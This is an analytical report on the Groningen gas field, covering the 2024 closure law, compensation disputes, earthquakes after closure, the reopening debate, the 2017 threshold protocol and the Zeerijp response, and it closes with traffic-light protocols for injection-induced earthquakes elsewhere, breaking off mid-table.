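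That spring, some senators resisted the bill to close the field for good. They doubted that supply was secure enough and asked for more information, and Vijlbrief threatened to resign if the bill failed. The ministry sent both chambers an additional analysis by GTS. According to a note from the ministry's directorate for Groningen and the subsurface (DG Groningen en Ondergrond), the possible shortfall in yearly volume would shrink quickly and disappear in 2027. A limited shortfall might return later that year if the floating liquefied gas terminal at Eemshaven lost its permit. The Senate debated the bill on 16 April and passed it, and the ban took effect on 19 April 2024.

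The closure has held since then, through a second energy crisis. Because parliament wrote the closure into law, a minister can no longer restart extraction by signing a new yearly decision, as was still possible in the winter of 2023. Majorities in both chambers would have to repeal or amend the Act first.

### Who pays

In June 2018 Shell and ExxonMobil agreed not to claim compensation for the gas left in the ground. In return, the state let them keep a larger share of the income from what NAM still extracted. *Groningen Gas* calls this a more equitable division of costs, and adds that the 2018 measures greatly reduced the programme for strengthening houses.

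That agreement assumed extraction would taper off towards 2030. When the state brought the end forward by seven years, the companies lost much of what they had bargained for, and both took the state to arbitration. A Belgian subsidiary of ExxonMobil brought a separate case in 2024 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors in energy projects sue a government for damages. The state argues that NAM caused the earthquakes and must bear the consequences.

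Dutch courts are deciding which bills the state may pass on to NAM. NL Times' *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company* (2026) reports two rulings from June 2026. In one, the court rejected a bill of about 526 million euros for the lost value of unsold houses, because the state had fixed the loss at a date when house prices had not yet settled. The ministry may try again with better reasons. In the other, the court upheld a charge of 268 million euros for handling damage claims in 2020.

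A state that closes an industry early may therefore have to pay for the closure, even when the industry has done obvious harm and has signed away part of its claim. The 1963 agreements contained no exit terms, so the two sides had to negotiate them while the earthquakes continued, and they are still arguing.

### Earthquakes after the closure

The faults are still moving because gas still flows slowly from high-pressure parts of the field to low-pressure parts, which changes the stress on the rock. EenVandaag's *Weer aardbeving in Groningen* (2026) says the earthquakes will probably take decades to end.

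The strongest earthquake since closure, at magnitude 3.4, struck Zeerijp on 14 November 2025. An earthquake in the same village in 2018 had led to the decision to stop extraction. In the early morning of 21 August 2026, a magnitude 2.8 earthquake shook Zandeweer, farther north. *Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that people felt it in several villages but that no damage or injuries were known that morning. On 1 December 2026, KNMI's automatic system recorded a magnitude 1.7 earthquake at Loppersum.

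The number of earthquakes is falling. Gore-Langton gives 31 caused by extraction near the field in 2025. AardbevingNL's unofficial *Overzicht van Nederlandse aardbevingen* covers the whole province, so its count is higher, with 39 in 2025 and 24 in 2026 up to 27 November. In 2013 there were well over a hundred. Sophie Hermans, then the responsible minister, told parliament that further earthquakes above magnitude 3.0 were possible, but that the number of earthquakes and the chance of a large one should continue to decline.

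For a while, the number of earthquakes fell more slowly than forecast. The forecasts come from the SDRA, a chain of eight computer models that starts with gas pressure and ends with the danger to people in each building. In its *Advies over de modelontwikkeling van de SDRA voor het Groningen-gasveld* (2025), SodM reports that it noticed in December 2021 that earthquakes had exceeded the forecast in almost every gas year since 2016–17. In 2019–20, 2021–22 and 2022–23, the count was outside the forecast's margin of uncertainty. Researchers had built and tuned the models for a field in production, and the models may no longer have worked once extraction wound down.

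According to studies by NAM and TNO, earthquakes seem to lag behind changes in pressure, so the field was probably still responding to earlier extraction when the models predicted it would have calmed down. This matters for anyone who wants to tie restrictions to an earthquake count, because during such a lag the count reflects past decisions about extraction.

SodM also asked a panel of independent scientists for advice. The KEM sub-panel's *Development of seismicity during pressure equilibration in the Groningen gas field* (February 2025) became public only in April 2026, when the government sent it to parliament. The panel was not worried by the deviation. It thought the models forecast the number of earthquakes surprisingly well and that adding the delay explained the remaining difference. But it found that the earthquake model had become too simple to reflect the range of views among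 scientists. It recommended two years of work to bring the best available knowledge into one final version, followed by surveillance from about 2027. KNMI and TNO would then check automatically whether earthquakes stayed within the expected range, and a significant departure would trigger a new risk analysis.

The panel also pointed to a gap in the model chain, whose building component assumes that each earthquake strikes an undamaged house. In Groningen, another earthquake may strike before the owner has repaired the damage from the last one. The panel considered it an open question whether this adds much to the risk.

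SodM departed from the panel's advice and saw no need for a final version. It did not expect the estimated risk to change much, and it feared that new adjustments to the models would unsettle residents. It also concluded that the excess of earthquakes was not statistically significant after all. Part of the argument for this is circular, because TNO had recalibrated the models using the years with too many earthquakes, which makes those years look less unusual. The better evidence is that the counts since 2023, which came in after the last forecast, have stayed within its margins.

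Experts in the region gave false reassurance for two decades, so the fear of unsettling people is a poor reason to leave a model as it is. SodM did not rule out a new analysis, however. Studies are still under way on how well buildings resist shaking and how the ground moves on the old dwelling mounds on which many villages stand, and their results may make one necessary. The government will wait for those results, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Gaswinning* (2026), the letter that made both pieces of advice public.

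The situation is less reassuring north of the field, where the sandstone continues but has water in its pores instead of gas. The falling pressure has spread into this area, and earthquakes struck there at Usquert and Warffum in 2025. SodM says activity between the two villages seems to be increasing and has asked for a separate study.

### Reopening the field, or sealing it

The remaining gas has become more tempting. Estimates of how much is left range from 450 bcm, the amount considered recoverable at closure, to 550 bcm, the figure in a 2026 Petroleum Economist feature that warned that dismantling the field could be a costly mistake. War in the Middle East drove up gas prices early that year. The opposition politician Joost Eerdmans said in a motion, *Motie Stop dichtstorten Groningse gasputten* (2026), that Dutch gas stores were 11 percent full in late February. By October, with the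 Strait of Hormuz under blockade, the government had lowered its target for filling the stores before winter to 64 percent (GIC, *Newsnight*, 2026), which the minister considered ample.

*Vragen van het lid De Vos (FVD)* (De Vos and Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026) records the government's refusal to reopen the field. De Vos, a member of parliament, asked whether Groningen gas would lower energy bills. Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, the minister for climate, said it would not. She explained that traders on the Dutch gas exchange had bought and sold more than 77,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, so extra gas from Groningen would not affect the price.

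That comparison is weak because traders resell the same gas many times. Actual deliveries on the exchange were 442 terawatt-hours, and 10 bcm of Groningen gas would contain nearly 100 terawatt-hours. Her better argument is that Groningen gas would be sold on a European market, where foreign buyers could outbid Dutch ones, so Groningen would bear all the risk of extraction while the benefit was spread across the continent.

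Few of the current proposals ask for a return to large-scale extraction. Daniël van den Berg, of Eerdmans's party JA21, has drafted a bill to make the field an emergency reserve. According to OOG Groningen's *Overheden Groningen en Noord-Drenthe willen dat JA21 wetsvoorstel over gaswinning intrekt* (2026), NAM would have to keep wells and installations available and extract small amounts to make sure they still worked, and it could extract more in a gas crisis. The wells can't stand idle for years and then produce gas, so even a reserve would mean some extraction every year.

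Time matters to both sides because NAM is filling the wells with cement. Garicano (2026), in *The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement*, argues that plugging the wells prevents no earthquakes or emissions, because extraction has already ended. In his view, its only purpose is to keep a later government from changing its mind, and if closing the field was right, voters and politicians will go on supporting the closure without the cement. He writes that the Mining Council, which advises the minister, thought it possible and preferable to mothball the installations. TNO has also advised against sealing every well, and Eerdmans's motion adds that engineers might one day want to use the wells to inject nitrogen and stabilise the rock.

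Garicano suggests that the Netherlands should have kept extracting and compensated the residents. He calculates that the remaining gas is worth about 200 billion euros, enough to give everyone in the province 150,000 euros and have 110 billion left. He leaves out the cost of strengthening houses and repairing damage, which *Groningen Gas* put in the tens of billions, and he uses prices from a crisis year to value gas that would take decades to extract. He also assumes that residents would accept money for living with the danger, although nobody has asked them.

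The regional authorities want the dismantling to continue. In *Initiatiefwet JA21 zet basis onder herstel van Groningen en Noord-Drenthe onder druk* (2026), the province of Groningen calls the closure the basis for safety and for restoring trust. The province's practical objection to reopening is that engineers decide which houses need strengthening on the assumption that extraction has ended. If it could resume, thousands of households still waiting for repairs would not know whether those decisions were still valid, or who would be liable for new damage. The province also cites the parliamentary inquiry's finding that national energy interests were put ahead of Groningen's safety when the two conflicted.

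The minister defends cementing the wells on the narrower ground that NAM has a duty to dismantle its sites now that the field is closed by law, and that sealing the wells is part of doing so safely. Garicano's claim that plugging does nothing for safety is too strong, since an abandoned well can leak. But this would justify sealing the wells eventually, and it doesn't explain why all of them must be sealed now.

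The remaining disagreement is about pre-commitment. The 2024 Act binds ministers, but a later parliament can repeal it, and a party was drafting a bill to that effect within three years. Filling the wells with cement is much harder to undo. Residents who watched officials put supply ahead of safety in 2013 have good reason to want a promise that doesn't depend on the next cabinet. But the country would also lose the option of using the field in an unforeseen emergency, when that might be justified. René Peters, TNO's director for energy infrastructure, says in *Energy security and gas security of supply require explicit choices* (2026) that a country arranges its security of supply "explicitly in advance, or implicitly when the system comes under pressure". A small reserve with strict conditions might have been a reasonable compromise if parliament had written it into the closure law. Because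 it was proposed in the middle of a crisis, it looks to people in Groningen like the start of a return to extraction.

Filling the wells with cement will make the closure hard to reverse, but not soon. Garicano counted 70 of 300 wells filled by August 2026. NAM's annual report, as summarised in OOG Groningen's *NAM maakte vorig jaar 400 miljoen winst* (2026), gives a total of 800 wells, along with 350 sites and 1,750 kilometres of pipeline, and NAM expects the work to take more than ten years. For part of that time, a government that wanted the gas badly enough could still reopen unfilled wells.

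## What did Groningen's written thresholds require, and did they work?

In September 2016 the minister, Henk Kamp, approved NAM's production plan on condition that the company write down how it would respond to worrying earthquakes. The resulting Measurement and Control Protocol took effect on 30 June 2017, the day SodM approved it. It replaced a temporary scheme that had two indicators and one alarm level. The new protocol had five indicators and three levels, but none of the levels required anyone to extract less gas.

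SodM had wanted a protocol like this for years. Its letter of approval, *Beoordeling Meet- en regelprotocol Groningen* (2017), describes the principle as keeping a hand on the tap. NAM would continue extracting gas but reduce extraction, in one area or across the whole field, when the measurements gave reason to. NAM wrote that earthquakes were inherent in gas extraction, so an earthquake was not in itself an abnormal event. Both the company and the regulator therefore saw the protocol as a way to manage a field in production. This aim is more modest than that of a shutdown threshold, but the protocol still had trouble achieving it.

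### The five indicators

| Indicator | What it measured | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Activity rate | Earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more in the whole field over the past twelve months | Watch 15, signal 20 |
| Earthquake density | Earthquakes of magnitude 1.0 or more per square kilometre over the past twelve months | Signal 0.25, intervention 0.40 |
| Peak ground acceleration (PGA) | Strongest horizontal shaking in one earthquake | 0.11 g counted as intervention level; 0.08 g in the 2019 regulation |
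| Peak ground velocity (PGV) | Highest speed of the ground in one earthquake | 32 mm per second counted as watch level; 50 in the 2019 regulation |
| Damage state | Unexpected damage to buildings | No measurable limit |

The activity rate and the earthquake density are trend indicators. For the activity rate, NAM counted only earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more because the network had recorded these reliably since 1993, so it could compare new figures with old ones. The density shows whether earthquakes are concentrating in one place, which a total for the whole field can hide. NAM calculated the density at each spot by weighting earthquakes in proportion to (1 − r²/R²)², where r is the earthquake's distance from the spot and R is the distance beyond which it no longer counted. Several small earthquakes close together could therefore cross the density limit while the activity rate stayed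 low.

Peak ground acceleration (PGA) and peak ground velocity (PGV) are event indicators, and NAM calculated them only for earthquakes above magnitude 2.0. NAM added PGV to the protocol because the speed of the ground helps predict damage.

The damage state was meant to show whether houses were more fragile than expected. Engineers grade damage from DS1 (cosmetic) through DS2 (the first damage to load-bearing parts) to DS3 (significant damage to those parts). NAM proposed to respond to "unexpected" damage in these grades, but hadn't yet worked out how much damage to expect. SodM advised waiting until the limits were measurable. The damage state never became a working indicator, and in 2019 the experts SodM consulted all thought it should be dropped, partly because it is hard to tell which damage earthquakes caused.

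NAM also listed eleven warning signs that had no numerical limits, including earthquakes in a new area, increasingly strong earthquakes along one fault, and land sinking faster than before. If any of these appeared, NAM would analyse it and discuss it with SodM, even if no indicator had crossed a limit. The list was a sensible precaution against gaps in NAM's models, since people had relied for years on a misleading KNMI estimate of the largest possible earthquake.

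### What had to happen after a crossing

| Level | NAM's team met within | NAM gave advice within | Who decided | Measures normally considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch (green) | A few days | A few weeks | NAM, after consulting SodM | 1 to 6 |
| Signal (orange) | 48 hours | One week | NAM and SodM | 1 to 8 |
| Intervention (red) | 24 hours | Two days | The minister | 4 to 10 |

NAM deliberately set the watch limits so low that it expected the field to be at that level almost all the time. A cut in extraction would take about six months to affect the earthquakes, and preparing a large cut could take another six, so the company wanted to start its analysis early.

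The ten possible measures ranged from light to heavy. Measure 1 was a special report on what had happened. Measure 4 was to prepare a restriction on one or more clusters (groups of gas wells), and measure 6 was to impose such a restriction. Measure 8 was a cut in volume, and measure 10 was to run only a small part of the field for a long period. NAM could normally take measures 1 to 8 without the minister, but measures 9 and 10 nearly always needed his approval because they would probably change the terms on which he had approved extraction.

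NAM could restrict a cluster by bringing its wells back into production more slowly or by keeping its output within 5 percent of a constant level. It could also turn a group of clusters down by 20 or 30 percent, or close them indefinitely. Some of these steps would move extraction to another part of the field without changing the total.

The listed measures did not include closing the whole field. The ranges of measures for the three levels overlapped, so NAM could consider preparing or imposing a restriction on a cluster at any level. NAM wrote that somebody would almost always intervene at once at the intervention level, but the lightest measure listed for that level was only to prepare a restriction. Crossing a threshold determined who had to meet, how quickly NAM had to give advice and who would decide, but not the outcome.

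To choose a measure, NAM would consider how much public impact the earthquake had, how alarming it was and whether it was unexpected. It would then look at technical feasibility, security of supply (which GTS would check), the effect on measures already in force and possible side effects, such as moving earthquakes towards more populated areas. It also asked for measures proportionate to its own business interests, though it added that safety came first.

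NAM thought an earthquake was less likely to justify a heavy measure if the models had predicted it, even at the intervention level. That makes sense for checking a model, since an event that fits the forecast gives no reason to change the model, but it is a poor test for deciding whether to extract less gas. A predicted earthquake damages houses just as much as an unexpected one, and a forecast of more such earthquakes is a reason to act.

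Manuel Sintubin, one of the outside experts who later reviewed the protocol, argued that a decision to intervene should depend only on the earthquake hazard, not on security of supply. SodM's *Evaluatie van het Meet- en regelprotocol voor Groningen* answers that supply played no role in the protocol, because the minister weighed it afterwards. SodM preferred this division of work, but NAM's text required the company to consider supply while preparing its proposal, so a measure could be dropped before the minister saw it.

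### Public unrest and the chance of dying

NAM stated that it had chosen the intervention limits mainly from values at which great public unrest had arisen in the past, or at which it expected such unrest. Reaching the intervention level did not mean the field had become unsafe. SodM found the limits acceptable, but called their justification brief and scattered and asked NAM to improve it.

The Netherlands had a separate safety standard. In 2015 the Meijdam committee advised the minister on how much earthquake risk was acceptable, starting from the principle that people in Groningen should not face more risk than people elsewhere in the country. It proposed that a person's yearly chance of being killed by a collapsing building, or by falling parts of one, should be at most 1 in 100,000. The calculation accounts for how much time the person spends in or next to the building. For existing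 buildings, the minister allowed a chance of 1 in 10,000 during a five-year transition.

If 10,000 people lived at the temporary limit, an average of one would die in an earthquake each year. The permanent limit would mean an average of one death every ten years. Nobody can measure a risk this small directly, and there may be no deaths for a long time even when the risk is far above the limit. NAM therefore had to calculate the risk with a chain of models, from gas extraction to earthquakes, shaking and collapsing buildings.

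SodM had long considered these calculations too uncertain to show whether NAM met the norm. It wrote in its 2017 letter that, until the models improved, "safe" had to mean reducing the chance of earthquakes as far as reasonably possible. But the Council of State said in its ruling that November that, if there was no other way to test extraction against the norm, it was better to use the calculation with a margin for uncertainty. SodM first did so after the Zeerijp earthquake.

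Basing limits on past unrest had some merit. People could compare a measured value with earlier ones, whereas the risk calculation depended on disputed models. Fear and damage also mattered, apart from the risk of death. But the protocol's colours alone could not show whether the houses were safe, because the field could cross an intervention limit while meeting the safety norm, or fail the norm for years without crossing any limit.

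### A cut agreed before the limit was reached

Between August 2017 and February 2018, five earthquakes led to six crossings.

| Date | Earthquake | Limit crossed | Value reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2017 | Appingedam, 1.8 | Density, signal | 0.26 | A report; no measure beyond a cut already decided |
| 30 August 2017 | Scharmer, 1.5 | Activity rate, watch | 16 | Covered by the same report |
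| 10 December 2017 | 't Zand, 2.1 | Density, signal | Above 0.25 | A report on 22 December |
| 8 January 2018 | Zeerijp, 3.4 | PGA, intervention | 0.11 g | Proposals from NAM, then SodM's advice to cut to 12 bcm |
| 8 January 2018 | Zeerijp, 3.4 | PGV, watch | 32 mm per second | Covered by the same proposals and advice |
| 8 February 2018 | Loppersum, 2.0 | Activity rate, signal | 21 | A short report; no further measures |

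The response to the first crossing began before the protocol existed. In November and December 2016, eight earthquakes of magnitude 1.0 or more struck between Appingedam and Loppersum, raising the local earthquake density to 0.20. More earthquakes in February and March raised it to 0.23. In April 2017 SodM advised the minister that, if the density passed 0.25, he should cut extraction across the field by 10 percent and avoid fluctuations. SodM explained in a technical annex how it had arrived at the size of the cut.

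This was the closest Groningen came to a response agreed in advance. It tied a specific number to a specific restriction, and SodM proposed it while there was still time to prepare. In May, before the threshold was crossed, Kamp decided to lower the extraction limit to 21.6 bcm from 1 October. When the Appingedam earthquake pushed the density above 0.25 in August, NAM analysed it and proposed nothing beyond this cut, and SodM agreed.

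Under the arrangement, nobody had to argue about the size of the cut after the limit had been crossed. It was still only advice, which Kamp could have ignored, and his decision in May was an ordinary ministerial one. He told parliament on 2 October, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2017), that the protocol worked in practice and was an effective way to monitor the situation.

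But the 10 percent cut could be used only once, and nobody had agreed on another cut for the next time the density crossed the threshold. In early December four earthquakes struck near Zeerijp and 't Zand, and the density passed 0.25 again. NAM sent its report twelve days later. While SodM was studying it, three more earthquakes raised the density to 0.34 by 29 December.

By then it was too late for a cut to prevent the Zeerijp earthquake ten days later. NAM estimated that a restriction took about six months to have any effect, so even an automatic cut on 10 December would have made little difference. The swarm of late 2016 was a more useful warning, more than a year ahead. SodM responded after five months and the cut began after eleven, which left about three months for the cut to take effect before the earthquake.

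### Zeerijp, step by step

On 8 January 2018, an earthquake of magnitude 3.4 struck near Zeerijp and was felt over a large area. The ground acceleration reached 0.11 g. *Special Report on the Garrelsweer Earthquake of 16th November 2021* compares this with 0.08 g at Huizinge in 2012, even though the Huizinge earthquake had a higher magnitude. The Zeerijp earthquake put the field at the intervention level for the first time. The earthquake density had also reached 0.38, just below its intervention limit of 0.40.

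By the next day residents had sent in hundreds of damage reports, and DutchNews.nl had already run the headline *Over 600 reports of quake damage, minister to cut gas production* (2018). NAM's first analysis was not due until the day after that. Wiebes evidently did not wait for the protocol before deciding that extraction should fall.

NAM met its deadline and sent SodM an analysis with some proposals on 10 January. NAM thought people felt unsafe in large part because damage claims were handled slowly. SodM disagreed with this emphasis and thought people felt unsafe mainly because the earthquakes kept damaging their houses.

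On 17 January NAM followed with a full report, which concluded that no measures were needed because the earthquakes of December and January fell within the uncertainty of its models. NAM nevertheless proposed closing the clusters around Loppersum and considering a small cut in volume. The conclusion follows the protocol's reasoning about expected events and shows the weakness of that reasoning. The strongest shaking ever measured in the field had crossed the highest limit, but NAM saw no technical reason to act because the model's margin was wide enough to include it.

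On 1 February, 24 days after the earthquake, SodM's *Advies Groningen-gasveld n.a.v. aardbeving Zeerijp van 8 januari 2018* recommended that the minister lower the maximum from 21.6 bcm a year to 12 bcm as soon as possible. SodM also wanted NAM to immediately close all five Loppersum clusters and keep fluctuations at the Bierum cluster within 20 percent. It feared more earthquakes, and stronger ones, if NAM increased production from these wells to meet demand during a frost.

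SodM based the 12 bcm figure on the safety norm. It used NAM's risk calculations with a margin that it thought gave about 90 percent certainty, and judged there was a reasonable chance the risk was already above the temporary limit of 1 in 10,000. At 12 bcm, the calculated risk would probably stay below the norm from 2018 to 2022. SodM warned that the figure looked more precise than it was. It also expected that production would have to fall further, because gas pressure would keep falling and earthquakes would probably increase again. A complete stop might be the only way to meet the norms in the long run.

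The protocol also set a standard for how large a cut was enough. SodM wanted measures that would bring the field back from red to green, meaning few earthquakes and little damage. It also considered public impact and alarm, as the protocol allowed, and thought these alone justified a substantial cut. This gave SodM grounds to go further than NAM, whose own models gave it no reason to act. But translating green into a production figure in cubic metres required a separate calculation, which neither NAM nor SodM had done before the earthquake.

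SodM probably did not need the protocol to give this advice. It had called for a large cut in January 2013, when there were no written limits, and in its letter of June 2017 it reserved the right to advise the minister at any time, whether or not he asked. The biggest changes since 2013 were that SodM was now willing to use the risk norm, the court had told the minister to justify his decisions better, and the public was far angrier. The intervention level did make it harder for NAM to treat the earthquake as routine, because the company had to produce proposals within two days even though it thought none were necessary.

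The minister, Wiebes, had no deadline. At the end of February, about seven weeks after the earthquake, he asked NAM to close the Loppersum clusters completely and limit regional fluctuations. The decision to end extraction came a month later. The yearly limit did not fall below 12 bcm until October 2019, 21 months after the field reached the protocol's highest level.

SodM had said the benefit would depend on speed. Closing the Loppersum clusters would lower extraction by only about 1 bcm a year, but could reduce earthquakes within three to six months. The field-wide cut would take about a year to have an effect around Loppersum. The protocol set a time limit for NAM's analysis, which took days, but not for the steps that would take months or years.

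The earthquakes around Zeerijp had already brought the activity rate to 20, so another one at Loppersum in February was enough to cross the signal limit, and two more soon brought the rate to 23. NAM sent a short report within a week but proposed nothing new, because a much larger production cut was already under discussion.

### An earthquake as strong that crossed nothing

On 22 May 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 3.4, the same as at Zeerijp, struck at Westerwijtwerd. It crossed no limit, not even at the watch level. NAM still acted as though it had, because of the public impact, and sent SodM a special report two weeks later.

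The protocol allowed this difference because its event indicators measured shaking rather than magnitude. The Garrelsweer earthquake of November 2021, which had a magnitude of 3.2, also shows how far the two can diverge. *Special Report on the Garrelsweer Earthquake of 16th November 2021* reports a maximum PGA of 0.03 g. A 0.2 difference in magnitude would normally change the ground motion by a factor of about 1.6, but the shaking at Zeerijp was almost four times as strong as at Garrelsweer.

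The different treatment of Zeerijp and Westerwijtwerd under the protocol was technically right. But the protocol's intervention limits were based on past unrest, and they failed by that standard, because Westerwijtwerd caused plenty of unrest without crossing any of them. People hear an earthquake's magnitude on the news within hours. They were unlikely to accept that one 3.4 was an emergency and the next crossed no limit, and NAM evidently did not expect them to.

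Discretion helped in this case because NAM did more than the protocol required. A company that wanted to do less could have pointed out that the earthquake had crossed no limit.

### What SodM learned in two years

SodM had planned to evaluate the protocol after a year. It discussed the protocol with NAM in May 2018, consulted outside experts, and held a workshop that December with regional authorities and residents' groups. In its 2019 evaluation, SodM concluded that the protocol had largely worked as intended.

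This is a fair description of the procedure. The network detected the threshold crossings, NAM wrote its reports, and SodM advised the minister. But the protocol's stated purpose was to limit damage and danger as far as reasonably possible, and the evaluation contains little evidence that it did so. The evaluation's most useful findings are about why that was difficult.

SodM called the Appingedam crossing in August 2017 a false trigger. The density counted all earthquakes from the past twelve months equally, and half of the sixteen that contributed to it dated from the previous November and December. Little was happening in August, but one isolated tremor was enough to cross the limit. SodM had seen the real problem, the swarm of late 2016, in time to give advice in April, four months before the indicator reached its limit.

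The density was equally slow to fall. In November 2017 it dropped below the limit because the previous year's swarm had begun to drop out of the count. Anyone relying on it would have thought the situation was improving, a few weeks before the swarm that led to Zeerijp. NAM watched the highest density in the field, so a lingering high value could also hide a new problem elsewhere until the density there exceeded that value.

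The experts suggested counting only the past six months, or giving recent earthquakes more weight. Either change would make the indicator rise and fall faster. But a shorter period contains fewer earthquakes, so chance has more influence on the result. SodM recommended the six-month period, and also wanted the two trend indicators to use the same minimum magnitude because the difference confused residents.

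All the experts agreed that NAM had been wrong to put trend and event indicators on the same scale of alert levels. Sintubin thought a good protocol should prevent a trend indicator from ever reaching the intervention level. That was impossible with peak ground acceleration (PGA), an event indicator, which jumped straight to red in the Zeerijp earthquake. At that point people first needed emergency help, information and a check for dangerous buildings.

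The single ladder also set deadlines that made little sense. SodM found that experts could not do a good analysis in a week, let alone in the two days allowed at the intervention level. Rushing the analysis would have been worthwhile for a measure that worked the next day, but a cut in extraction took months to work. The protocol could have required emergency action within hours and given the experts a few weeks to advise on extraction. Alternatively, NAM and SodM could have done the analysis beforehand, as SodM did in April 2017, leaving only the decision to be made.

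Residents' groups were willing to wait longer for a sound report, as long as someone told them work was under way. They were more bothered by having to look for information in several places, and many people wanted it on paper. SodM recommended putting all earthquake information in one place and stating clearly who would tell residents what, and when, after an earthquake.

The evaluation also found that effective measures were becoming harder to identify. Some earthquakes were now occurring far from any well that NAM could still turn down, so a local production cut would take longer to affect them. Earlier measures also had lasting side effects. For example, the 2014 cut around Loppersum had left the pressure there higher than in the rest of the field, so it would keep falling for longer and could keep causing earthquakes. Security of supply largely determined how far total production could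 fall.

This weakens the idea of keeping a hand on the tap. Adjusting production is useful if the danger responds soon afterwards, and at Groningen it did not. The trend indicators could show that the danger was increasing, but operators could not use them to control it precisely.

### The limits become law

The Act of 17 October 2018 put the minister in charge of extraction from January 2019. From then on, NAM could not take measures of its own, and the protocol's division of decisions between NAM, SodM and the minister no longer applied.

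In October 2019 the ministry moved the limits into the Mining Regulation (Staatscourant, 2019). NAM now had a legal duty to report within two weeks of a crossing, with possible proposals for reducing the risk. An earthquake counted as a crossing if ground acceleration reached 0.08 g, about the level at Huizinge, or if ground velocity reached 50 millimetres per second.

Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Resultaten UHT, communicatieprotocol* (2019) explains that the regulation contained the "measuring" part of the old protocol, and that the "control" part was already in the amended Mining Act, which also let the minister intervene during the year. The minister accepted SodM's requests to set several warning levels and to require NAM to propose temporary measures.

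The regulation could impose duties only on the company, as the ministry pointed out when SodM asked for clear rules on communication. But when the limits became legally binding, the company no longer had any say over extraction. The minister did, but had only a general duty to protect safety.

A year later Wiebes revised the limits, largely on SodM's advice. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat van 13 oktober* (2020) adopted the six-month period and set a minimum magnitude of 1.2 for both trend indicators, because the network had probably recorded all earthquakes of that size since 1995. The values are still yearly rates, so twenty earthquakes in six months count as forty a year.

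| Level from October 2020 | Earthquakes per year | Density per square kilometre per year | What NAM had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low activity | Up to 30 | Up to 0.30 | Regular half-yearly reports |
| Above-average activity | More than 30 | More than 0.30 | Notify the minister and SodM within 48 hours |
| High activity | More than 40 | More than 0.40 | Notify them within 48 hours, analyse the earthquakes and compare them with the forecast |

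The new activity limits are twice as high as the old ones mostly because they count smaller earthquakes. With b close to 1 in the formula log N = a − bM, lowering the minimum magnitude from 1.5 to 1.2 multiplies the count by 10^0.3, or about two. The new limits of 30 and 40 therefore correspond roughly to the old watch and signal limits of 15 and 20. The main change was in the required response. At the old signal limit, NAM had to advise on measures it could carry out within weeks, whereas at the equivalent limit in 2020 it had to write an analysis.

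The names of the levels also changed, from "watch", "signal" and "intervention", which described what people should do, to "low", "above-average" and "high", which described only the earthquakes. The ministry thought the old names no longer fitted a system in which the minister set extraction every year.

NAM also no longer had to propose ways to reduce the risk. SodM had asked for that requirement in 2019 but now advised dropping it, because extraction was falling so fast that no further measures were possible. SodM would have dropped the extra analysis too, but the minister kept it so that he could check that there was nothing more to do and that the models were still reliable.

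Dropping the duty made some sense, because the limit on extraction was by then 8.1 bcm a year and production was expected to end soon. A proposal from NAM would probably have changed little. But the change removed the last rule that linked a crossing to a possible restriction, and it is most useful to have possible measures in writing when everyone expects never to need them. The ministry estimated that dropping the duty would save NAM only ten hours of work, worth 2,750 euros.

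The density had already crossed the old limits again in September and December 2019. In autumn 2021 it crossed the upper limit of the new scheme. *Special Report on the Zeerijp Earthquake Swarm starting 4th October 2021* (van Elk and Uilenreef, 2021) describes how a swarm near Zeerijp took it past the first limit and a magnitude 1.7 earthquake at Westeremden on 8 November then raised it to 0.42. NAM responded with the analysis the regulation required, which runs to more than 260 pages. It compares the shaking from the main earthquakes in detail and examines how one of the faults slipped. Its summary proposes no change to extraction, because NAM no longer had to suggest one.

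Gas extraction has ended, but the rules in Staatscourant (2025) still require monitoring. The holder of the Groningen licence, or its last holder if the licence has lapsed, must measure ground shaking and the number and density of earthquakes of magnitude 1.2 or higher.

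## How well do thresholds that halt operations limit earthquakes elsewhere?

Pumping fluid into the ground can also cause earthquakes, and regulators often make operators follow a traffic light protocol. On green, the operator continues as planned. On yellow (amber in some protocols), it continues with caution, for example by pumping more slowly. On red, it has to stop. The threshold for red is usually an earthquake magnitude.

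Braun and Danesi (2024), in *Comparison and calibration of Traffic Light Protocols applied in different countries*, distinguish two kinds of traffic light protocol: communication schemes, which classify measurements and report them to the authorities, and reaction schemes, which require the operator to slow down or stop. Groningen's protocol was mostly a communication scheme, so its history provides little evidence of what a compulsory stop can achieve, and injection projects are a better test.

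The relevant projects elsewhere are enhanced geothermal systems and hydraulic fracturing, which both force fluid into rock to crack it. Geothermal operators crack deep, hot rock so that water can later circulate and bring up the heat, while hydraulic fracturing cracks shale to release gas or oil. The extra fluid pressure counteracts some of the force that holds a fault closed, so the fault slips more easily. Injection usually takes days or weeks per well. A company that stops therefore loses a well or a project, whereas a stop at Groningen would have meant a country losing its main gas supply.

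Regulators still disagree widely about how large an earthquake should halt operations. *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* (Verdon and Bommer, 2020) lists thresholds of magnitude 0.5 in the UK, 1.0 in Ohio, 2.7 in California, 3.5 in Oklahoma, and 4.0 in Illinois and around Fox Creek in western Canada. An earthquake of magnitude 4.0 releases almost 180,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 0.5.

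### The first traffic light

Julian Bommer and colleagues designed the first traffic light protocol for a geothermal project at Berlín in El Salvador, and described it in 2006. The weakest houses nearby were adobe, which cracks easily. The designers estimated how fast the ground could move before these houses were in danger, then calculated what magnitude of earthquake at the depth of the well would shake the ground that fast.

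The largest earthquake at Berlín had a magnitude of 4.4 and struck after pumping had stopped. According to Verdon and Bommer, peak ground acceleration was around 0.8 g, about seven times the value at Zeerijp, and ground velocity exceeded the red limit. But nobody reported damage, probably because the peak was brief.

Verdon and Bommer prefer to base the decision to stop on an earthquake's magnitude, partly because a network can calculate it quickly even if one instrument fails, while the strongest shaking may occur where there is no instrument. They would use measurements of shaking later, to help decide whether work can resume.

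### Three stops and a near miss

| Project | Red light | Largest earthquake before the stop | Response | Largest earthquake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, Switzerland, 2006 | The highest of four levels combining magnitude and ground velocity | 2.6 | Operator ended injection | 3.4, a few hours later |
| Pohang, South Korea, 2017 | 2.0 | 3.2 | Injection resumed four months later | 5.5, about two months after the last injection |
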